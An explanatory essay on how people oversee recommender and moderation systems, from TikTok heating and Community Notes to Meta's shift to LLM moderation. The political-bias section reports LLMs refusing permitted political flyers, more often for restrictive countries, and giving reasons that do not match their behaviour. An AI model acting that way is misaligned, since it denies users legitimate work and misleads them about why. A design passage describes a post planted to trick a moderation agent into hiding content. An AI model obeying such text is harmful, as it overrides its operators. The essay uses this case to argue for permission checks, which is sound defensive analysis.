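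TikTok employees who "heated" a video chose it for promotion, much as an editor chooses a front-page story. Newspaper readers know that an editor made the choice, but TikTok didn't label heated videos, so viewers could reasonably think the algorithm had found them. Creators who got fewer views because of heating had no decision they could challenge. The employees were accountable only to TikTok, which could discipline them for breaking its rules.

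A month later, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Twitter had changed its ranking to favor Elon Musk's posts after his post about the Super Bowl received fewer views than President Biden's. According to the report, about 80 people worked on the problem, and engineers multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk called the article bogus.

If the report is right, this was an unusually clear case of human control. The software did what Twitter's owner, Musk, wanted, and the result could be traced to him. He understood it and knew that people would blame him for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a weapon as under control in a comparable case, where a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. But nobody at Twitter could require Musk to explain the change or reverse it. A rule requiring a human to make such decisions would have made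 no difference, because Musk made this one himself.

Article 11 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, requires services to set up ways for staff to intervene manually. It also requires them to show information that fits "mainstream" values in prominent places, such as home pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows. Under the rules, users can switch off personalised recommendations, and services must provide a channel for complaints.

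Companies are accountable under these rules, but mainly to the state. Suppose a reviewer in China removes the brown-water post from a list of popular searches because it embarrasses local officials. The woman can complain to the company, but the company has to apply the same standard the reviewer used. Her post might have done better under an automated system that ranked posts only by replies.

### Newsroom rules and the Politico arbitration

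Editors are already responsible for what their newsrooms publish, and many newsrooms have written rules to keep it that way as they adopt AI. The best-known shared standard is the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders launched in November 2023. A commission of 32 specialists from 20 countries wrote it, according to the European Federation of Journalists (2023), which took part.

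The charter's ten principles include keeping people central to editorial decisions and holding outlets accountable for everything they publish. Under the charter, editors should define what each AI system is for, watch its effects and keep the ability to turn it off. The charter doesn't require them to approve each item, so a newspaper could follow it and still let software arrange the stories on its home page, if editors had set the rules for doing so.

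The charter has no means of enforcement. The European Federation of Journalists regretted that it didn't mention press councils, the bodies that hear complaints about newspapers in many countries. WAN-IFRA (2023), an international association of news publishers, joined the discussions but declined to endorse the charter because of publishers' concerns. It continued to support a separate set of principles that publishers had agreed among themselves.

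A union contract can be enforced, and journalists at Politico, a US political news organisation, have gone to arbitration over the AI terms in theirs. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect their jobs. It also required that AI used in newsgathering have human oversight and comply with Politico's ethical standards. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) quotes a union officer who called the case one of the first major tests of such protections.

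The dispute concerned two AI tools at Politico. Live Summaries published AI-written accounts of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of the home page. Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers. In November 2025, the arbitrator found that Politico's use of both tools had broken its union contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the union's account of the ruling. Nobody had edited the summaries before publication or corrected their factual errors afterwards, and no editor had reviewed the reports. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

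"Human oversight" could mean any of the five forms. Politico's managers had chosen the tools and could have turned them off at any time, so people had set the rules and had the power to stop. But the arbitrator criticized the lack of editing before publication and of correction afterwards, which suggests he expected something closer to approval of each item.

Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision, Press Gazette reported. The two sides then negotiated over a remedy. In May 2026, the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

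The rule bound Politico because the union could take a breach to an outside arbitrator. But reaching the agreement took 21 months from the first grievance in August 2024. Politico used Live Summaries for the vice-presidential debate that October, after the union had begun to complain. The contract also protects only the people who signed it, so neither a reader who had relied on a mistaken summary nor a politician whose speech the software had left out could have brought the case.

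## How limits on automated decisions are built into software

Politico's contract required human oversight of its AI tools, but nothing in the tools stopped the company from publishing unedited summaries. A service can instead build a limit into its software, so that a decision can't take effect until a person has acted, or can't go beyond bounds a person has set.

### Confidence thresholds and the review load

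The simplest limit is to send human reviewers only the posts that a classifier scores with low confidence. Whether a company can afford this depends on how many such posts there are.

Suppose people publish 100 million posts a day on a service, and 1% of them, or a million, break a rule. A classifier flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 950,000 correct flags and 990,000 wrong ones. More than half of the flagged posts break no rule, even though the classifier labels about 99% of all posts correctly. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag, the work takes about 16,200 hours a day, or about 2,700 people reviewing for six hours each.

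The company can reduce this with two thresholds. Suppose the software removes the 700,000 flagged posts with the highest scores, of which 680,000 break the rule, and leaves up the 840,000 with the lowest scores, of which 70,000 break it. People review only the 400,000 in between, which takes about 560 reviewers. But each day the software removes 20,000 permitted posts that no one has reviewed, and leaves up 70,000 violating posts that full review could have caught.

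It could also have people review only posts that are about to reach a large audience. If one post in 1,000 passes 10,000 views, and flagged posts do so at the same rate, only 1,940 flags a day would need review.

| What people review | Posts a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged post | 1,940,000 | 2,700 |
| Flagged posts in the uncertain band | 400,000 | 560 |
| Flagged posts about to pass 10,000 views | 1,940 | 3 |
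| Every post about to pass 10,000 views | 100,000 | 140 |

Flagged posts may spread faster than average, but 14 people could review them even at five times the usual rate. The last row shows that 140 reviewers could check every post that was about to reach a large audience, including those the classifier missed. With 1,400 reviewers, about half the number needed to review every flag, the company could spend five minutes on each of these posts. Software would still decide what happened to the other 99.9% of posts, some of which do serious harm to a few people.

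Reviewers still never receive the posts that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, such as dozens of genuine photographs of brown water that resemble past hoaxes. A company can look for such errors by having people check a random sample of the automatic decisions. Checking 1% of the 700,000 removals would take ten reviewers.

This problem persists with LLMs. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the things LLMs handle poorly, and a model may misread a joke yet give its answer a high confidence score. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for public comments on how such systems should route posts to people.

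### Models trained to defer

A threshold takes account of the classifier's uncertainty but not of whether the reviewer would do any better. Engineers can train a model to compare the two, using past posts for which they have the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct one. The model should pass a post on when

chance the model is wrong × cost of an error > chance the reviewer is wrong × cost of an error + cost of the review

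If the model has a 30% chance of misjudging a post in Welsh and an error costs the company a dollar, the expected cost of letting the model decide is 30 cents. A human review costs ten cents. A reviewer who doesn't read Welsh might be wrong 40% of the time, which would raise the expected total to 50 cents. A Welsh speaker who is wrong 5% of the time would lower it to 15 cents, so the model should defer to her.

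The method depends on the record of past reviews. If the "correct" answers are whatever most reviewers said, the model treats their shared mistakes as correct. If the company later replaces the Welsh speaker, or halves the time she gets for each post, the model keeps deferring in the same cases until someone retrains it. The model also selects which cases people see. An editor who wants to check every removal of a post about the town's water needs a fixed rule that sends those removals to her, because the model might be confident about all of them.

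### Queues ordered by reach and harm

A reviewer can only help a post while people are still reading it, so the order of her queue matters. A service might use a formula such as

priority = chance the post breaks a rule × expected further views × harm per view

In an invented example, the brown-water post has a 30% chance of being a harmful hoax, 50,000 further views to come and a harm score of 3, which gives it a priority of 45,000. A threat against a councillor has a 60% chance of breaking the rules, 100 further views to come and a harm score of 200, so it comes second with a priority of 12,000. If someone at the company raised the threat's harm score to 1,000, its priority would be 60,000 and it would come first. The reviewer has authority over both posts, but the person who sets the harm scores decides which one she gets to in time.

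The forecast of further views can also be badly wrong, so the software should recalculate it as a post spreads. Otherwise, low-priority posts may wait indefinitely. X accepts a version of this problem in Community Writer, its AI system for drafting fact-checking notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system starts with the posts with the most user demand and takes the newest first within each queue. When a backlog builds up, the latest posts still get quick attention, while older ones wait.

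The service also has to choose whether to keep recommending a post while it waits in the queue. If it does, the reviewer's decision may come too late. If it holds the post back, the reviewer has something close to item-level approval, but a shortage of reviewers suppresses posts that nobody has judged. A time limit on the hold reduces that risk, but somebody must decide whether the post goes out or stays hidden when time runs out.

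### Reserved slots and exclusions

Software can give an editor direct authority over individual items by reserving a place for her choice. In a feed of 35 posts, she might choose the third post for everyone in a town, while the ranking algorithm fills the other 34 places. An exclusion list removes any post on it, whatever its score.

Both have to run after the ranker, or a later step may undo them. They also have to cover every route to the reader. A post that editors have excluded from the feed may still reach people through notifications or a list of popular topics if those use separate software.

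Slots become outdated when nobody maintains them. If the editor reserves third place for a warning about the water on Friday and the supply is safe again on Saturday, the warning stays up until somebody removes it or it reaches a set expiry date. Staff can also misuse slots, as they could with TikTok's "heating".

A boost is weaker than a slot because it only adds points to an item's score. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied one in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For about a week, the platform boosted the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

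In a sample of 200,000 users, only 18.5% of those assigned to the boost got a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. About a third of the sample never opened the app during those hours, but excluding them would raise the figure only to about 27%. An editor therefore can't rely on a boost to show everyone a warning about the water.

The clips also seem to have kept people up. During the campaign, users assigned to the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the platform removed the boost, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

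Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the ranker missing information about users' tastes. The ranker had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. When those users watched a clip, the ranker updated its estimates. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in treated users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of current-affairs news was 1.3% lower.

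Random assignment makes the rise in night use credible, though the rise is surprisingly large for a change to at most one in 400 recommendations. The explanation is less certain because the researchers inferred it from the contents of people's feeds and can't fully rule out that the celebrities made users like the platform more. They expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences are barely larger than their standard errors.

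If the explanation is right, removing an override doesn't undo its effects. An editor who keeps the brown-water story in third place for a week also adds a week of clicks on it to the ranker's training data, and those clicks may change what readers get afterwards. To prevent this, the company would have to mark the views that came from the editor's slot and leave them out when it retrains the ranker.

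### Approval for changes

The people who set rules and objectives have the widest authority. The weights, thresholds, prompts and written policies they set are usually stored in files, and a company can limit their authority by configuring the software to use a changed file only after a named person other than its author has approved it.

This works badly if the approver has too many changes to consider or can't tell what they do. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, platforms tend to change their ranking weights often. The approver learns very little from a request to raise the reply weight from 5 to 6. She could judge the change better if the software ran both versions on a sample of past feeds and showed her which posts moved most and whether local news ranked lower.

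Changes to prompts need the same approval, even though they can look minor. Replacing "false claims about health" with "misleading claims about health" might triple the number of posts that an LLM removes. The approval should also cover changes to the model, because a new version can make different decisions with the same prompt.

Companies also need a faster way to make changes in emergencies, such as a spam attack, and people in a hurry will be tempted to use it for ordinary changes. Software can discourage this by cancelling an emergency change after a day unless somebody approves it, though none of these limits restrains an owner who can dismiss the approver.

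### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

A recommender agent needs tighter limits than a ranker because it chooses its own steps. Its operator could write in its prompt, "Never hide a post about public health without an editor's approval." The model processes that sentence along with the rest of its input, including the posts, and produces whatever response its training makes likely. The instruction makes the model more likely to ask an editor, but the model may not recognise that the brown-water post is about public health. Someone could also write "an editor has approved hiding the posts below" in a post, and the model might treat this as true. A model that follows the rule 99.9% of the time will break it about 1,000 times in a million decisions.

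A permission is a check in ordinary software outside the model. The operator gives the agent a function that puts a post in an editor's queue with a proposal to hide it, but no function that hides the post. If the model tries to hide the post anyway, the software rejects the request. The check works even if the model misunderstood the rule or somebody tricked it, because no text that the model reads or writes can change the check. The agent must also have no access to the file that lists its permissions.

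Permissions also have gaps. An agent that can't hide the brown-water post but can reorder the feed could put the post last, with much the same effect, so the operator also has to limit how far the agent can move a post. Permissions can't express a request such as "nothing that just makes me angry", because applying it takes judgement. It makes sense to use instructions for choices the operator is willing to leave to the model, and permissions for limits the model must not cross.

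### Community Notes

X's Community Notes uses several of these limits. Contributors write notes that correct a post or add context, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note under the post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. Twitter began the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting LLMs write notes too, while leaving all the ratings to people. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

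Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the scoring model. It counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each one as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how lenient this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is apart from anyone's viewpoint. The last two numbers in the formula place the rater and the note on a single axis of viewpoints. If they are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. The software finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right, so people who rate notes alike end up close together.

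Suppose note A under the brown-water post gives the water company's test results and note B says the council is lying again. In this invented example, μ and i_u add up to 0.4 for every rater.

| | Helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) | Prediction for a rater at +0.6 | Prediction for a rater at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Note B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

If nine out of ten raters are at +0.6, note B has a higher average (0.88) than note A (0.85). But a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear, so only note A can. The fitting procedure strengthens this effect by penalising large values of i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes support to shared viewpoints where it can.

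*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes X's current rules for notes. X recalculates the scores every hour, requires a note's viewpoint score to be between −0.5 and 0.5, and applies several other checks. A note's status can change for two weeks and then locks.

This design is cautious and slow. In Laprevotte's analysis, the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. A note with 20 ratings needs average support of 0.58 per rating, after allowing for the raters' leniency and viewpoints, while a note with 100 needs only 0.44. He examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed the other main checks, and estimated that a third would appear if they received more ratings of the same quality. Many never get those ratings, because contributors move on to newer posts. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

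He proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes X has already published. Applied to past ratings, this rule would have published about 36,000 more notes, which raters found about as helpful as those that only X's method published. Whether people would rate the same way under a new rule is unknown.

X's engineers also had to decide which disagreements the scoring model would represent, and they chose only one. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted a version with two axes to 213 million ratings. The first corresponded to left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 72% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 12% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes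 may just have been less helpful. But a note can unite left and right and still divide people by their trust in public health agencies, and a model with one axis can't represent both disagreements separately.

Requiring agreement can also leave a false claim without a correction. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, Renée DiResta (2026) describes viral claims that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and the state's governor disputed the claims, and people and AI writers submitted notes, but no note got enough support across viewpoints to appear.

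### AI writers in Community Notes

X limits its AI writers through the permissions in its interface. An AI writer can request posts, test a draft, submit or delete a note, and look up its ratings, but the interface has no function for rating or publishing notes. A new writer must first submit 50 notes that pass automated checks for working links, abuse and opinion. Of the 65 accounts that had started this trial by June 2026, 32 went on to submit notes for rating. After the trial, a writer's daily quota depends on how its notes are rated. Broadly, if its helpful notes exceed its unhelpful ones by 10% of all its rated notes, it may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it may submit 500.

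AI accounts now write most of the Community Notes that appear on X. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. It later emerged that X itself ran most of the successful accounts. In *Briefing*, DiResta (2026) and two colleagues reported that in September, the six accounts that use X's Community Writer produced 55% of the notes rated helpful and more than 90% of all AI-written notes. They argue that X has taken back much of the power it had given users.

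Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, reply in effect that people still make the final decision. Their system uses the same interface as outside writers, must meet the same conditions and depends on the same raters. The number of helpful notes a day has risen by 86% since AI writers began contributing. In June, AI writers wrote the only notes on 42% of the posts with a helpful note, so a lot of their work adds to what people do.

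People decide which notes appear, but only after software has rejected most of the drafts. In June, Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes. Other models left about 40,000 for people to rate, and about 3,600 were rated helpful. Once a note has three ratings, another model starts estimating its chances of being rated helpful and may delete it before more people have voted. The system produced 52% of the helpful notes using only 22% of all ratings. This filtering saves volunteers' time, but they can't restore a good draft that the software has discarded.

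The quota is also looser than it appears. Forty thousand notes in 28 days is about 1,400 a day, nearly three times the maximum for one account, and X can submit that many because it runs several accounts. DiResta adds that X's engineers can use its data and its Grok models for free, while outsiders have to pay. She approves each of her own bot's notes before submitting it, which would take a large staff at X's volume.

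X has since let software help revise notes as well. In Collaborative Notes, which X launched in February 2026, an AI model drafts a note when a contributor requests one, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. The system then decides whether a new version is "a meaningful improvement", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). People's approval means less if the text can change afterwards, so a strict version of the limit would require new ratings for every substantial revision.

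### Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

Someone who hears an appeal needs to know what happened to the post. If the brown-water post did badly on Monday, an engineer investigating on Thursday needs Monday's weights, thresholds, prompts and model versions, along with the post's scores and the name of anyone who intervened. She needs to see that the post scored 0.22 before the discount for strangers' posts, not just its final score of 0.165.

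A complete log would be enormous, since the software in the woman's town alone places posts 3.5 million times a day. A company could keep full records of removals, demotions and overrides, and for ordinary rankings store only what it needs to recalculate them. Recalculating is less reliable with an LLM, which may produce a different answer when it runs again, so the log has to contain its original answer. An explanation that the model writes afterwards can't replace that record, because it may not describe what produced the decision.

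Outsiders can check how X scores Community Notes because it publishes the ratings and the scoring code. Andreou and Sirivianos used both to recalculate the notes' scores. In an early test, when they compared a published note with one that X had rated unhelpful, the published note had the higher recalculated score 99.3% of the time. Against all unpublished notes, the figure was 88%. The match is close enough to test the general method, but not to explain every decision. Nobody outside X can do the same for a personalised feed, because the calculation depends on each reader's private history.

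### Rollback and emergency stops

People who monitor a feed need a way to act on what they see. A rollback restores an earlier version of the weights, prompt or model, and an emergency stop switches a feature off. The company has to keep the earlier version usable and let the engineer on duty act without asking a manager. It also has to decide what readers will get while a feature is off. A chronological feed is the obvious replacement for a broken ranker, but it lets in more spam and may fail under the load if engineers have never tested it with all users at once.

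Stopping an automated system can also cause harm. Switching off a faulty hoax classifier would restore the brown-water post, along with every real hoax it was holding back. Separate switches for separate functions are safer, because an engineer can then stop automatic removals while the classifier continues to send posts to reviewers.

Neither tool can restore everything. If an engineer restores Monday's weights on Thursday, the software will apply them to data that includes three more days of clicks and follows, so readers won't see the same feed they saw on Monday.

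## How human and automated decisions compare in practice

Having a person make a decision costs money and takes time. It's worth doing if the person decides better than the software would or catches its mistakes. The evidence on both points is limited, partly because the companies with the most data publish very little of it.

### An editor and an algorithm at a German news site

Claussen, Peukert and Sen's *The Editor and the Algorithm* reports a field experiment at a large German news site. Some readers saw a story that the site's editor had chosen for everyone, while others saw one that an algorithm had picked for each of them based on what they had read before. The researchers compared how often the two groups clicked.

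On average, the algorithm got more clicks than the editor. The editor did better when the site had little data about a reader and when there was major breaking news. More data about a reader improved the algorithm's choices, but the gains soon became small. The researchers calculated that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

The paper attributes the results to differences in the information available to the algorithm and the editor. The algorithm has detailed but narrow information about each reader. The editor knows far more about the news but can't tailor her choice to each of thousands of readers.

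Suppose a town newspaper has 1,000 online readers, of whom 500 like football and 500 like local politics. Football fans click on a football story 10% of the time, politics readers click on a politics story 8% of the time, and each group clicks on the other's story 2% of the time. An editor who shows everyone the football story gets 60 clicks. An algorithm with data on every reader's taste gets 90, but if the readers are new, it has to choose at random and gets about 55. If the town's water then turns brown and 15% of all readers would click on a story about it, the editor gets 150 clicks by showing it to everyone, while an algorithm that relies on past clicks has no data yet that favors the story.

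The experiment predates today's language models. An LLM could read the first report about the water and work out that every resident needs to see it, so the editor's advantage with breaking news may have shrunk.

An earlier version of the paper also found that personalised recommendations narrowed the range of news people read. This matters for a town as well as for each reader, because neighbours who see different front pages are less likely to discuss the same problem.

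### What clicks leave out

A click shows that a headline attracted a reader, but not whether the story was accurate, whether the reader finished it or whether they were glad to have read it. If the golf tournament would have got more clicks than the brown water, the newspaper editor's front page would count as a mistake in an experiment that measures success by clicks.

The comparison is therefore a little unfair to editors, who usually care about more than clicks. A fairer one might involve asking readers a week later whether they knew the water was unsafe. Journalists from other papers could also rate the two selections without knowing which was the editor's. But journalists may prefer selections like their own, and readers may not want what journalists rate highly, as the reaction to added news in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests.

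### Meta's move to language models

Moderation should be easier to score than curation, because the reviewer or model is applying a written rule. Meta is now running the largest comparison of human and automated moderation, though mostly in private.

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. It promised to switch only where the systems had consistently done better than its existing methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

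Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report from June that LLMs had already taken over more than half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers. For some types of content, Meta wanted the share to reach about 90% by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported that this would save billions of dollars. Meta denied that cost was the motive and cited quality instead. It said that in its tests, the LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations.

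Both of Meta's figures are relative to the results of human reviewers. Suppose 10,000 posts break a rule, and human reviewers find 6,000 of them and wrongly remove 600 innocent posts. By Meta's figures, the LLMs would find 6,600 and wrongly remove 522. That would be an improvement, but 3,400 posts that break the rule would still be up.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the testing in general terms. Before letting a system act, the company compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Presumably the experienced reviewers supply the correct answers and the system is measured against ordinary reviewers, but the description doesn't make this clear. Meta reports the results without giving the number of posts, the languages or the time reviewers had for each post. The time matters because it is much easier to outperform a reviewer who has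 30 seconds than one who has five minutes and can look at the rest of the conversation.

In earlier results reported by Meta, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another detected that somebody had logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer who sees it alone, but together they suggest a stolen account. As at the German news site, software does well when the useful information is spread across a lot of data about behaviour. Whether a joke about the town's councillors is hateful depends on other information, such as what people in the town mean by it.

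### What Meta's employees describe

Employees gave the Guardian a much worse account of the change in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams" and said some teams they tried to contact no longer existed. They said the AI systems often removed harmless posts because they missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They also said users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta responded by citing its figures of 13% and 10%, and said users could appeal.

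The employees and Meta could both be right, because mistakes can fall overall while rising in some languages. Suppose that in a test, human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on posts in English and 100 on posts in other languages, while the LLMs make 800 and 157. Total mistakes fall by 13%, from 1,100 to 957, but mistakes in other languages rise by 57%. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but a system can cover a language and still moderate it poorly. Publishing the results for each language would show whether this is happening.

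The employees' account has its own weaknesses. The people who spoke to the Guardian see the cases that go wrong, and some may fear for their jobs. Meta also cut staff while introducing the LLMs, so some of the trouble may come from having too few people to fix mistakes, whether humans or LLMs made them. But employees are well placed to notice how long a wrongly removed post stays down, which a test of accuracy on a set of posts doesn't measure. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also cites an insider's complaint that the models still hid harmless content and had too little oversight for such a fast change.

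Meta's regular reports give results for the whole service but don't separate human decisions from automated ones. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision", its measure of wrongful enforcement, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. That figure looks much better because the total includes all the posts nobody would consider removing. People publish hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, so 0.1% would be hundreds of millions.

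The same report credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. This is some evidence that the models work outside a test. However, Meta had said in March that it would also start using AI tools to measure prevalence, so part of the drop may be due to the change in measurement.

### TikTok and the Oversight Board

RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter, reported in July that TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs, and gave this as an example of companies replacing moderators with AI. The plan is weak evidence of the quality of AI moderation, since a company might accept slightly worse decisions if they were much cheaper.

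The Oversight Board has cautiously welcomed the change at Meta. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write that LLMs could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages that companies have neglected. They also list risks, including bias, invented facts and failure to keep up with a sudden crisis. They want regular audits of how the systems perform and want Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They think moderation needs independent oversight whether people or AI systems do it.

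This seems right because it doesn't assume that either is better. The board has since had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and is preparing guidance for the industry. The access should make its advice better informed, but outsiders won't be able to check the advice if the evidence stays confidential.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Human reviewers are inconsistent. Two may disagree about the same joke, and one may be stricter in the morning than at the end of a shift. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labelled the samples. A measure that rises by about half when reviewers' training and procedures change is an unreliable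 standard for judging software.

The work also harms the people who do it. Reviewers may spend whole days looking at abuse and violence. Meta agreed to provide counselling in a 2020 US settlement, and it lets reviewers blur images and remove the colour. RMIT notes that a recent Australian study questioned whether these techniques help. Sparing people this work is one of the best reasons to automate it, but automation moves some of the harm to people who label data for AI companies, who also have to classify disturbing material. One trainer who tested safeguards for Meta said he had spent days pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile.

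Software doesn't get tired and can apply the same rule to every copy of an image, so an error on one copy is repeated on all of them. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town post the same photograph of brown water as a warning. If each copy goes to a different reviewer, and each reviewer has a 15% chance of mistaking it for a hoax, about 850 copies stay up and the town still gets the warning. A classifier might also be right about 85% of posts in general, but if it misclassifies this photograph, it removes all 1,000 copies and the whole town misses the warning.

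A 2022 Oversight Board case shows how automation can spread a person's mistake. A Meta reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, yet the image stayed in the bank. Software faults can also spread quickly. Meta says that a bug very briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. The Verge reported in 2022 that a ranking bug had increased views of harmful posts on Facebook for six months.

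Repeated errors are easier to correct, at least in principle. An engineer who removes the cartoon from the bank fixes the problem for everyone, while retraining thousands of reviewers takes months and works imperfectly. But somebody has to notice the pattern. In the Colombian case, hundreds of successful appeals didn't lead to a fix because nobody had connected them to the bank.

### Political bias in the models

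A classifier learns from examples a company has chosen. An LLM's decisions also reflect whatever its developer trained into it, which may include political attitudes that no moderation policy mentions.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI by asking each to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of the requests about places where people can speak freely and 34% of those about places that restrict speech. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* lists Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States in the first group, and Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey in the second.

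Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned the country's laws on insulting the monarchy. Thai law did not apply, because the requests came from Australia and the models ran mainly on computers in the United States. Some models' refusals stated a general rule against criticising named leaders, but the same models wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles. The board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused.

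The models didn't refuse more often when the researchers asked for opinions about the restrictive governments. But when the models gave opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting those governments, often because of the danger to protesters. That advice may be sensible for somebody in Phnom Penh, but it makes less sense for somebody in Sydney.

The board used a small number of prompts and doesn't claim to know what caused its results, which could be the training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. Newer models have replaced several of those it tested. More importantly for moderation, the study tested what models would write, not what they would remove, and a model that refuses to write a flyer against a king might still leave one up. A company could test removals by taking 1,000 posts that criticise a leader, changing only the name and the country, and comparing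 how often its model removes each version.

If the bias carries over, it will be hard to see, because the policy would still permit political criticism and reviewers would get only the posts the model was unsure about. A company could also change the bias quickly by changing the model. According to the Financial Times, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

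Older systems have political biases too, and some of them come from decisions about what to build. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review of Meta's effects in Israel and Palestine, which found that Meta's software detected possible violations in Arabic at much higher rates than in Hebrew, probably because Meta had built a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

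### Whether a reviewer corrects the machine

A reviewer who is shown the software's decision acts as a check only if she notices when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it.

The classic experiments come from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. People without the aid did better. A moderator judges language and pictures instead of instrument readings, but she also sees a suggestion that is usually right, and she has many more cases waiting.

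Suppose a model suggests decisions on 1,000 posts and is wrong about 100. A careful reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but also overrules 20 correct suggestions, leaving 80 wrong decisions. A hurried reviewer corrects 10 errors and overrules 5 correct suggestions, leaving 95. With the hurried reviewer, the company has paid for 1,000 reviews and has only 5 fewer wrong decisions than the model would have made alone. The company may not notice, because the hurried reviewer agrees with the model 98.5% of the time, which could equally mean that the model is excellent.

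To check whether a reviewer is judging posts herself or just accepting the model's suggestions, a company could add posts with deliberately wrong suggestions to her queue and count how many she corrects. It could also have her decide on some posts before she sees the model's suggestion. This takes longer, so a company in a hurry probably wouldn't do it.

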